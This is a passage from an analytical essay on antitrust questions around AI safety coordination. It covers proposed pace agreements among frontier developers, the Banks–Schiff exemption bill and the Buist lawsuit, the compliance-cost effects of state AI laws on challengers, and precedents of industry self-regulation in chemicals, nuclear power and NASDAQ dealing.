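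| Letting a competitor's staff judge an outsider's model | *Hydrolevel* | Risky for the company and the board |
| Agreeing not to release models that fail a safety test | *Eliason*, engineers' case | Uncertain, better if the test is narrow and objective |
| Agreeing on a maximum speed of research | Carmakers' cases, engineers' case | Probably unlawful |

Hovenkamp writes in The Monopoly Problem that members may agree among themselves not to deploy or use a product identified as unsafe. But a test so strict that every new model failed would amount to an agreement to slow down, and a court would probably recognize it as one.

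Competitors may watch and match one another without breaking the Sherman Act, provided they do so independently. OpenAI's idea of public limits on perplexity is therefore much safer legally if each developer sets its own limit than if all of them agree on one, although the economic effect could be the same. Public offers still carry some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, acted against the advertising company Valassis because its chief executive had used a call with investors to propose terms for ending a price war. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A hostile lawyer could call that a similar proposal.

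On 18 September, lawyers for four consumers made a related argument in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action filed in a federal court in California. The suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint has no leaked documents and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. It relies on the order of public statements. Amodei wrote that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver, Sam Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that the companies had been working together for several weeks.

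The plaintiffs would need evidence that the companies had agreed on how fast to move, and this is the weak point in their case. OpenAI confirmed work on a standards body, not on a joint slowdown. Asking the government for permission to coordinate also fits poorly with the claim that the companies already had a deal. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether they did.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

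Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July that would make a pace agreement legal under some conditions. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

- **Sharing information or assistance** about an AI security risk, in good faith.
- **Agreeing to delay or limit** the development, training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce such a risk. The companies must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that describes the risk and the scope of the restriction.

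The bill lists the risks that qualify, including theft of a model by a hostile state, help with building weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and self-improvement that could lead to any of these. Security must be the exclusive purpose of the cooperation, with no more than "an insubstantial part" serving anything else. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they met this condition.

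The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which foreign laboratories train their own models on the answers of American ones. Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), describes the second exemption as covering limits on the deployment of high-risk models. In the bill's text, the exemption also covers development and training, and it isn't confined to high-risk models. Google endorses the bill.

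The bill lacks several protections that one might expect. Companies must give notice of an agreement but needn't wait for approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long the agreement can last. The notices stay secret, so a competitor might never learn that an agreement existed. The bill forbids companies to use the information-sharing exemption for price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts, but it doesn't apply that rule to the exemption for delays. A price agreement wouldn't fit the exemption for delays, but a boycott might, because the bill allows limits on the "use" of AI without requiring that the AI belong to the companies making the agreement. Cloud providers could perhaps agree not to host an open-weight model if they could prove they did so only for security.

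An earlier version gave the authorities more power to protect competition. Representative Bob Latta offered it in June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It required notice to the FTC as well as the Attorney General, and either could deny the exemption to companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". In the July bill, the Attorney General can stop an exempt agreement only by showing that it would probably increase the overall security risk from AI. An agreement sincerely meant for safety would therefore remain legal even if it badly hurt a competitor, which seems to be the bill's most serious flaw.

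The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*), and its House counterpart, H.R. 9914, is before the House Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*). Neither appears to have become law by early December. Earlier in the year, senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but it does not appear to have become law either.

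Amodei's essay probably made the bill harder to pass, because it turned an obscure security proposal into a request from the market leaders. On 15 September two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, rejected any exemption at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee, where the bill is pending. Hawley said "Absolutely not", according to Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. The same day the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But he had also said in August that competition among AI developers looked healthy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*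 (2026), so the FTC may well want to protect that competition.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

The companies want one mainly because the law is uncertain. Anthropic has said that clearer rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", as quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Lawfare suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have kept them from testing unreleased models, where outside testers could do more good. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from competitors. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Schnabel runs the Law Reform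 Institute, which endorsed the bill.

The Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors without issuing a replacement. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) says this hurts start-ups most. The old guidelines presumed that most cooperation was lawful if the participants together held no more than 20 percent of the market, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The three leading AI developers together would probably have exceeded that share anyway. The two agencies began seeking comments on new guidance in February 2026, according to ProMarket.

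On the other side, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and set out how companies could hold safety talks in the meantime. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

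At least three existing routes could help:

- **An official opinion.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.
- **The standards law of 2004.** A standards organisation that notifies the authorities gets the rule of reason and pays only single damages if it loses. It must be open, balance different interests and allow appeals, so a board that three companies control might not qualify. Its member companies get no extra protection.
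- **The Defense Production Act.** The government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and participants gain a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would do. The government used this law in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

A business review letter would probably be enough for the board's planned work on testing and audits, but it would not stop customers from suing. If ten million subscribers pay $20 a month and a court finds that an unlawful slowdown cost each of them $2 a month, the damages would be $240 million a year, or $720 million after the court triples them.

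The dispute is therefore mostly about the pace agreement. The companies have good reason to want an exemption for it, because they would probably break the law without one. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei as asking only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Law360 reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Defense Production Act might offer a way to slow down with the government's involvement, although nobody has tested whether it covers an agreement to build less of something. Neither that law nor the Banks–Schiff bill would bind the European Commission, which could still fine the companies for the agreement's effects in Europe.

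## Do safety rules shut out smaller competitors?

Safety rules can push smaller companies out of a market even when antitrust law permits them and nobody intended that effect. The AI laws passed so far by American states largely spare small companies. The companies most at risk are probably those just big enough to challenge OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a private board could burden them more than the state laws do.

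### Why a company might welcome a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political power would prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because new companies would rush in to share the subsidy. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new major airline start since Congress created it in 1938.

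Stigler probably went too far. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, defends a milder version, that even rules that improve health or safety on balance can weaken competition (summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs so much that large drug companies can afford it far more easily than small ones. This version seems to fit AI better because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

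The politics of California's AI safety law, SB 53, also fit Stigler's theory only in part. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, supported the bill, but the technology industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after Salop and Scheffman's paper of that name (1983). The paper compares it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it can be profitable even if the rivals stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company.

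Their model has one dominant company and many small rivals. Suppose a rule adds *R* dollars to what it costs the rivals to supply one more unit, and *L* dollars to the dominant company's average cost. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, the market price rises by

R × (1 − s)f / ((1 − s)f + e).

Here *s* is the dominant company's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy *e* percent less and the rivals supply *f* percent more. The dominant company profits from the rule if the price rises by more than *L*. With a share of 60 percent, *e* = 1 and *f* = 2, every dollar of extra cost to the rivals raises the price by 44 cents, so the dominant company gains if the rule costs it less than 44 cents per unit. With a share of 90 percent, the price rises by only 17 cents, because the rivals supply too little for their costs to affect it much.

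Most safety work doesn't fit this formula well. Testing a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so it doesn't add to the cost of serving another customer. A fixed cost like this reduces competition mainly by making companies leave the market or never enter it. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* extends the theory to this case and shows that raising rivals' fixed costs is profitable over a certain range. For AI, the important question is therefore whether compliance costs enough to change a challenger's decision to compete.

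### The same bill for a large and a small company

Suppose that complying with safety rules costs every developer $50 million a year. The figure is only illustrative.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $60 billion | 0.08 percent |
| $5 billion | 1 percent |
| $500 million | 10 percent |
| $200 million | 25 percent |

The largest company in the table earns $50 million in about seven hours. The smallest needs three months.

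A small company would probably pay less, because it has fewer models to test and fewer incidents to report. But it would still pay a larger share of its revenue, even if most of the cost grows with revenue. If only $10 million of the $50 million is fixed, the company with $200 million in revenue pays about $10.1 million, or 5 percent of its revenue, which is around sixty times the share that the largest company pays.

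Complying with current state laws probably costs a company much less than $50 million a year, because the laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so few companies would spend $50 million a year just to avoid them. The state also charges large developers pro rata shares of the cost of running its new AI office. If New York bases those shares on revenue, the charge would take the same percentage of each developer's revenue.

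### Who writes the test

Companies that write a safety test are likely to choose one they can already pass, even if they act in good faith, because they know their own methods best and may think them the safest. A competitor that works differently then has to change or replace its methods.

California and New York both noted that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, which describe how a company manages catastrophic risks, and then made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. A company that already had one needed to do little more, while a newcomer would have to start from scratch. Lawmakers had a good reason to copy an existing practice, but the effect resembles Salop and Scheffman's example of the product standard.

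The planned board could also influence what the two laws require. A large developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates industry consensus best practices. If the board publishes standards and most leading developers adopt them, regulators may treat those standards as the consensus. A challenger could still follow another method, but it might have to explain why in public and defend its choice to a regulator.

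### When approval becomes a condition of doing business

A voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice if customers, insurers or suppliers insist on it. Airia, which sells AI governance software, expects the duties in Illinois's new AI law to reach other businesses through contracts and procurement. Airia would profit from that, so its forecast is weak evidence, but large buyers often pass their legal duties on to suppliers.

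A future law could also let developers meet a legal requirement by getting the board's approval. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that does not appear to have passed, would similarly let a developer meet one of its requirements by accepting the safety rules in the European Union's AI code or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

Few depositors will trust a new bank that lacks deposit insurance, and Stigler reports that the federal insurer used its power over that insurance to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 percent. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it could not get liability insurance, government contracts or cloud computing without the board's approval. No insurer, government or cloud provider appears to have announced that it will require that approval, so this danger is still hypothetical.

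### When a delay protects the leader

A compulsory wait before release hurts a market leader less than a challenger, because the leader can keep selling its existing model. Suppose a start-up has $240 million, spends $20 million a month and has no other product. It can survive for a year, and a 90-day wait uses up a quarter of that time before it earns anything. Mills reports that some market commentators also expect pace agreements to hurt challengers most, because challengers rely on improving their models quickly to compete with companies that have already secured their chips.

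A waiting period can hold back challengers only if they have to wait too. A wait that binds only the three companies helps outsiders catch up, as the earlier calculations on lead times showed. If everyone waits 90 days, a company six months behind stays six months behind. A company about to overtake the leader loses three months of sales as the market's best developer, and the leader gains them. The delay keeps the ranking the same for that period but doesn't necessarily change who wins in the end.

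Customers pay for delays as well. Stigler cites a study that found natural gas under federal price review cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a single state. The study attributed the difference to the administrative costs of the reviews, including delay.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some safety duties are impossible for a company that publishes its model's weights. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a user, correct a flaw or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't do any of these things with their copies. A rule that required developers to monitor every user or to be able to shut a model down would therefore effectively ban open-weight releases.

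Such a ban would help the three companies, which mainly sell access to models on computers they control. It would remove some of the cheapest alternatives to their products, including the Chinese open-weight models.

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it cannot take the model back, and users can remove the safeguards. This can make it impossible to comply with safety rules, but it can also make the model dangerous if, for example, it could help someone build a biological weapon. A rule against releasing such a model might be right even though it would reduce competition. The harm to competition is harder to justify if the rule also covers open-weight models that pose no such risk.

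The state laws mostly avoid this problem. California and New York require large developers to describe how they protect the weights of *unreleased* models, so a company that deliberately publishes its weights doesn't violate that duty. A business that downloads a frontier model and adapts it also appears to fall outside the laws, because they define a frontier developer as someone who used, or intends to use, the necessary computing power. The board has not published any rules, so it isn't yet clear whether they would also avoid the problem.

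### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best measurements of how a technology rule affects competition come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the European Union began enforcing on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies collect and share personal data, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018 and record which suppliers each one used. The software connected through France, so each website treated it as a European visitor.

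One week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers, and the market had become 17 percent more concentrated. Websites tended to drop small suppliers and keep large ones, especially Google and Facebook. Concentration rose whether or not a website asked its visitors for consent, which suggests the websites' own choices caused the change. Johnson and colleagues think businesses may prefer large suppliers because they offer a better product or lower legal risk.

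The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year. Only advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, still had fewer suppliers per website than before the law, by 6 percent, and was 6.3 percent more concentrated. The cause of the recovery is unclear. Websites' use of such suppliers had been growing for years and might have grown anyway, and Johnson and colleagues had no suitable group of unaffected websites for comparison. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so website owners may have stopped worrying about enforcement.

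*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found a similar rise in concentration. Websites cut their connections to suppliers even when their audience was outside Europe and the law did not bind them.

These results are probably the most relevant to the fear that customers will demand the board's approval. A hospital choosing an AI supplier faces much the same decision as a website choosing an advertising company, and it may pick a well-known name to be safe. But the GDPR applied to small suppliers as well as large ones, whereas the state AI laws put their main duties on large developers. The effect may also have faded more because enforcement was weak than because the market was able to recover.

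The evidence on apps shows larger effects but is less reliable. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2 percent. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the smaller choice of apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32 percent.

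The claim that the law drove out a third of all apps looks much too strong. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the same time. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day, more than a month before enforcement began. Developers on Apple's store had to comply with the same law, but that store shrank by only about a tenth afterwards and had been shrinking almost as fast before.

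The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because Janßen and colleagues found a similar fall in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up could not have affected. They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so the true figures may be higher.

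Few of the businesses behind these apps resemble a frontier developer. Many earn so little that a modest legal bill is enough to shut them down, while a company that trains frontier models has already raised a great deal of money. The study is a better guide to how safety rules might affect the thousands of small businesses that build products on other companies' models, if the rules ever applied to them.

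### The burden on companies in the middle

Small companies often escape rules, and large ones can spread the cost of complying. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of each job across the American economy consisted of complying with regulation. It uses government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. By its most conservative measure, the average company spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on this work.

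Companies with around 500 employees spent the highest share of their wage bill on compliance. Their share was 47 percent higher than that of the smallest companies and 18 percent higher than that of the largest. The smallest companies' share was therefore about a fifth lower than the largest companies', which contradicts the common belief that regulation always weighs most on small business.

Trebbi and colleagues found two likely reasons why the burden rises with company size at first and later falls. It rises because many rules exempt small companies or require less of them, and it falls because large companies can hire full-time compliance specialists. The study found no sign that inspectors' treatment of companies varied enough with size to matter.

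The study leaves out some costs that could matter a lot in AI. It covers only existing companies, so it misses any that regulation kept from starting. It also omits the initial cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, and payments to outside lawyers and auditors. It measures size by number of employees, but an AI company can earn a lot with a small staff. The pattern probably still holds for AI even though the 500-employee figure doesn't, because AI laws also exempt small companies and large AI companies can also hire specialists.

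### Whom the state laws spare

Defenders of AI safety laws reply that the laws don't apply to small companies. California's law includes the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to its text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). California, New York and Illinois all use nearly the same definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model. This should also make compliance cheaper, since a company can reuse much of its work from one state in another.

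The laws set two thresholds. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

In California and New York, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer above the threshold must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments and regularly report on the risks of using its models internally. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which will begin in 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

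An early State Senate version of New York's RAISE Act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. The final version follows California's threshold instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A start-up that has spent $300 million on computing but earns $50 million a year would have had the full duties of a large developer under the early version, but has only the light duties under the final one.

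The thresholds therefore protect well-funded newcomers in their first years, when they have a strong model but little revenue, as well as companies too small to compete. A newcomer controlled by a large company is not protected, because its parent's revenue counts too.

The protection ends abruptly. A company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million takes on all the duties of a company with $60 billion in revenue. In the illustrative example, those duties would cost it $50 million, while its sales would have grown by only $20 million. It may also have little time to prepare. Before the governor signed the Illinois bill, Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reported that the bill allowed 90 days between a company's crossing the threshold and the start of its audits. Trebbi and colleagues found the same burden on mid-sized companies, although it may not last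 long in a fast-growing industry. If the company's revenue doubled every year, the cost would fall from 10 percent of revenue to 2.5 percent within two years.

The thresholds may also change. From 2027, a California agency must review the definitions every year and recommend updates. According to the law, models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and the state may then need more legislation.

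The board's planned threshold depends on a model's capability instead of its developer's revenue. The table compares it with the state laws.

| Company | State laws | The board, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Small business using other companies' models | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Start-up with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue | Light duties | Covered once its model is capable enough |
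| Challenger with a frontier model and $600 million in revenue | Full duties | Covered once its model is capable enough |
| Market leader | Full duties | Covered |

A capability threshold makes more sense for safety than a revenue threshold, because a dangerous model is no safer when its developer earns little. But it is worse for competition, because it starts to apply to a challenger around the time its model becomes good enough to take customers from the leaders. A start-up that California and New York would regulate lightly could face the board's full requirements, at least if it needed the board's approval to do business.

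Small companies may also have less influence over a private board than over a legislature. Stigler noticed that politics tends to favour small firms. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest 3.8 percent. The revenue threshold in the state AI laws is a similar concession to small companies. A board set up by three large companies would have less reason to make such concessions, because it has no voters to please.

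### The larger cost of computing power

The cost of computing power keeps far more companies from the frontier than safety rules do. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, one training run at the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. That figure excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, and the leading developers spend much more.

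A $50 million compliance bill would be a serious burden for a company that could barely afford one such run, but it would add just 2.5 percent to the $2 billion a year that a challenger spends on computing to keep up with the leaders. Mills similarly argues that most start-ups cannot get enough high-end chips and so drop out before compliance becomes an issue.

The leaders have other advantages. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identifies four bottlenecks: computing power, data, product distribution and access to models. Large technology companies control much of each and can use that control to decide which newcomers succeed. Corrigan expected the industry to become less competitive over time, for reasons that don't depend on safety rules.

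Much of the three companies' protection from competitors would exist without safety rules, which weakens the claim that the rules would entrench them. The rules could still do harm, because if only a handful of companies can afford to compete at the frontier, losing even one to a badly designed rule would matter a lot. Money for computing is also easier to raise than money for compliance, because investors can expect computing to produce a better model.

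A safety rule would hurt smaller competitors most if it restricted their access to computing power. A challenger with good investors could probably pay a $50 million compliance bill, but it could not train a competitive model if the large cloud providers refused to rent chips to developers the board had not approved. Google, one of the board's three founders, is also a large cloud provider.

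## What happened in industries that policed themselves?

Self-regulation has made some industries safer and let others overcharge their customers. American nuclear operators probably run safer plants because of an institute they founded. A body dominated by stock dealers, however, ignored a practice that cost investors money for years. Industries that police themselves seem to behave better when an outsider knows what they are doing and can punish them. New competitors suffer most when they need permission from a body that has reason to protect existing companies.

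Three questions help compare the cases: whether safety or conduct improved, whether fewer new companies entered the industry, and who could punish a company that broke the rules. The second is the hardest to answer because an industry can end up with a few large companies for reasons unrelated to its regulator. Public officials controlled entry to the airline and credit rating industries, but both belong in the comparison because they show whether state control prevents entrenchment.

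### Chemical companies without penalties

The closest precedent for a board without penalties is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing their pollution, but each company decided by how much. Members also graded their own progress, and a decade later the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

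King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme against a public federal record of toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others in the same branch of the industry:

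relative emissions = E − (a + b·s + c·s²).

Here *E* is the plant's weighted emissions and *s* is its size. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* describe how emissions usually rise with size in that branch and year. A positive result means the plant pollutes more than expected for its size.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists such adverse selection among the main problems of self-regulation. Another is moral hazard, where members adopt the rules on paper but don't fully carry them out.

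King and Lenox also found that members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This result is less certain because the gap was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for permanent differences between companies, although that test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have appeared slower because they reported their emissions more accurately. The safest conclusion is that joining did not make companies clean up faster.

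Weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. Between 1988 and 2001, taking part raised a plant's weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent, but it prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. A plausible reason is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. An AI board might similarly do more to prevent theft of its members' models than harm to outsiders.

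The industry later added independent checks. In 2002 it answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification by an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. The auditors mainly checked management systems, and a company can have good procedures without polluting less. The planned AI board intends to accredit auditors, so it matters a great deal whether those auditors would test the models or only read the paperwork.

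As the law became stricter, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements also fell, from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent by 2002, according to Quality Digest. This makes it hard to credit the programme with later improvements. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017, but it doesn't compare its members with other companies.

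Responsible Care does not appear to have kept anyone out of the industry. Only 160 of roughly 1,500 chemical companies belonged to it in 1996, and the others kept making chemicals. Nash points out that companies can get many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining.

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

The nuclear industry built a stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, so the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every American nuclear operator joined. INPO sends teams of experts, including staff from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. It shares the results with the heads of the member companies, which puts the chief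 executive of a badly run plant under pressure from the others.

Safety improved greatly. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Over the same period, average reactor output rose from under 60 percent of the maximum to about 90 percent, so the safety gains did not come from running the plants less.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to INPO. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute closely and judged it highly successful. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, and the operators gained experience. Since every operator joined, researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry.

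INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC could then make its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Poor grades from INPO also carry a financial penalty, because the mutual insurer that the operators own together considers the grades when it sets premiums. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and two co-authors, 2026) proposes a similar insurer for frontier AI companies. It would enforce standards and review incidents with the companies' own money at stake.

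Almost no new competitors entered nuclear power for decades, but INPO was probably not the reason. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before 1979 because of high costs and slower growth in electricity demand.

Most of INPO's members were regional monopolies when they founded it, so an operator that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. The lack of competition also let them share their methods freely. An AI board would lack this advantage because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers. Each of them therefore has more reason to cut corners and to use the board against the others.

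### Dealers who left their own prices alone

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became part of FINRA in 2007, could fine or expel its members, and the SEC supervised it. It also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers called market makers quote one price at which they will buy a share and a higher one at which they will sell. The difference between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price quoted by any dealer, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors.

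NASDAQ dealers could quote most shares in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. When dealers quoted only in quarters, the inside spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, could not fall below 25 cents. At that spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

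Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that on 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day. Christie and colleagues had each dealer's quotes for Apple and Microsoft, and virtually all of those dealers changed their quoting in unison.

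The dealers did this in an industry that was not concentrated. Nasdaq had 512 market-making firms at the end of 1995, and the average stock had eleven. By the standard formula for cartels, eleven equal companies can collude only if their discount factor, the value today of a dollar received next period, is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. The dealers' discount factor was close to 1, because every dealer's quotes appeared on a shared screen and the others could spot cheating within minutes. Cheating also brought in little extra business, because dealers usually filled their own customers' orders at the best price on the screen, whoever had quoted it.

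Some economists think the wide spreads had an innocent explanation. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributes them to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer regardless of who quotes the best price, so dealers gain little by quoting a better one. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, show that when prices can move only in fixed steps, competition does not necessarily push spreads down to cost.

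These explanations may account for some of the width, but they fit poorly with the sudden change in May 1994. They also leave out the pressure among dealers. The SEC reviewed thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls and found that some dealers harassed or refused to trade with others who narrowed a spread. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could post quotes anonymously, as one would expect if they feared retaliation.

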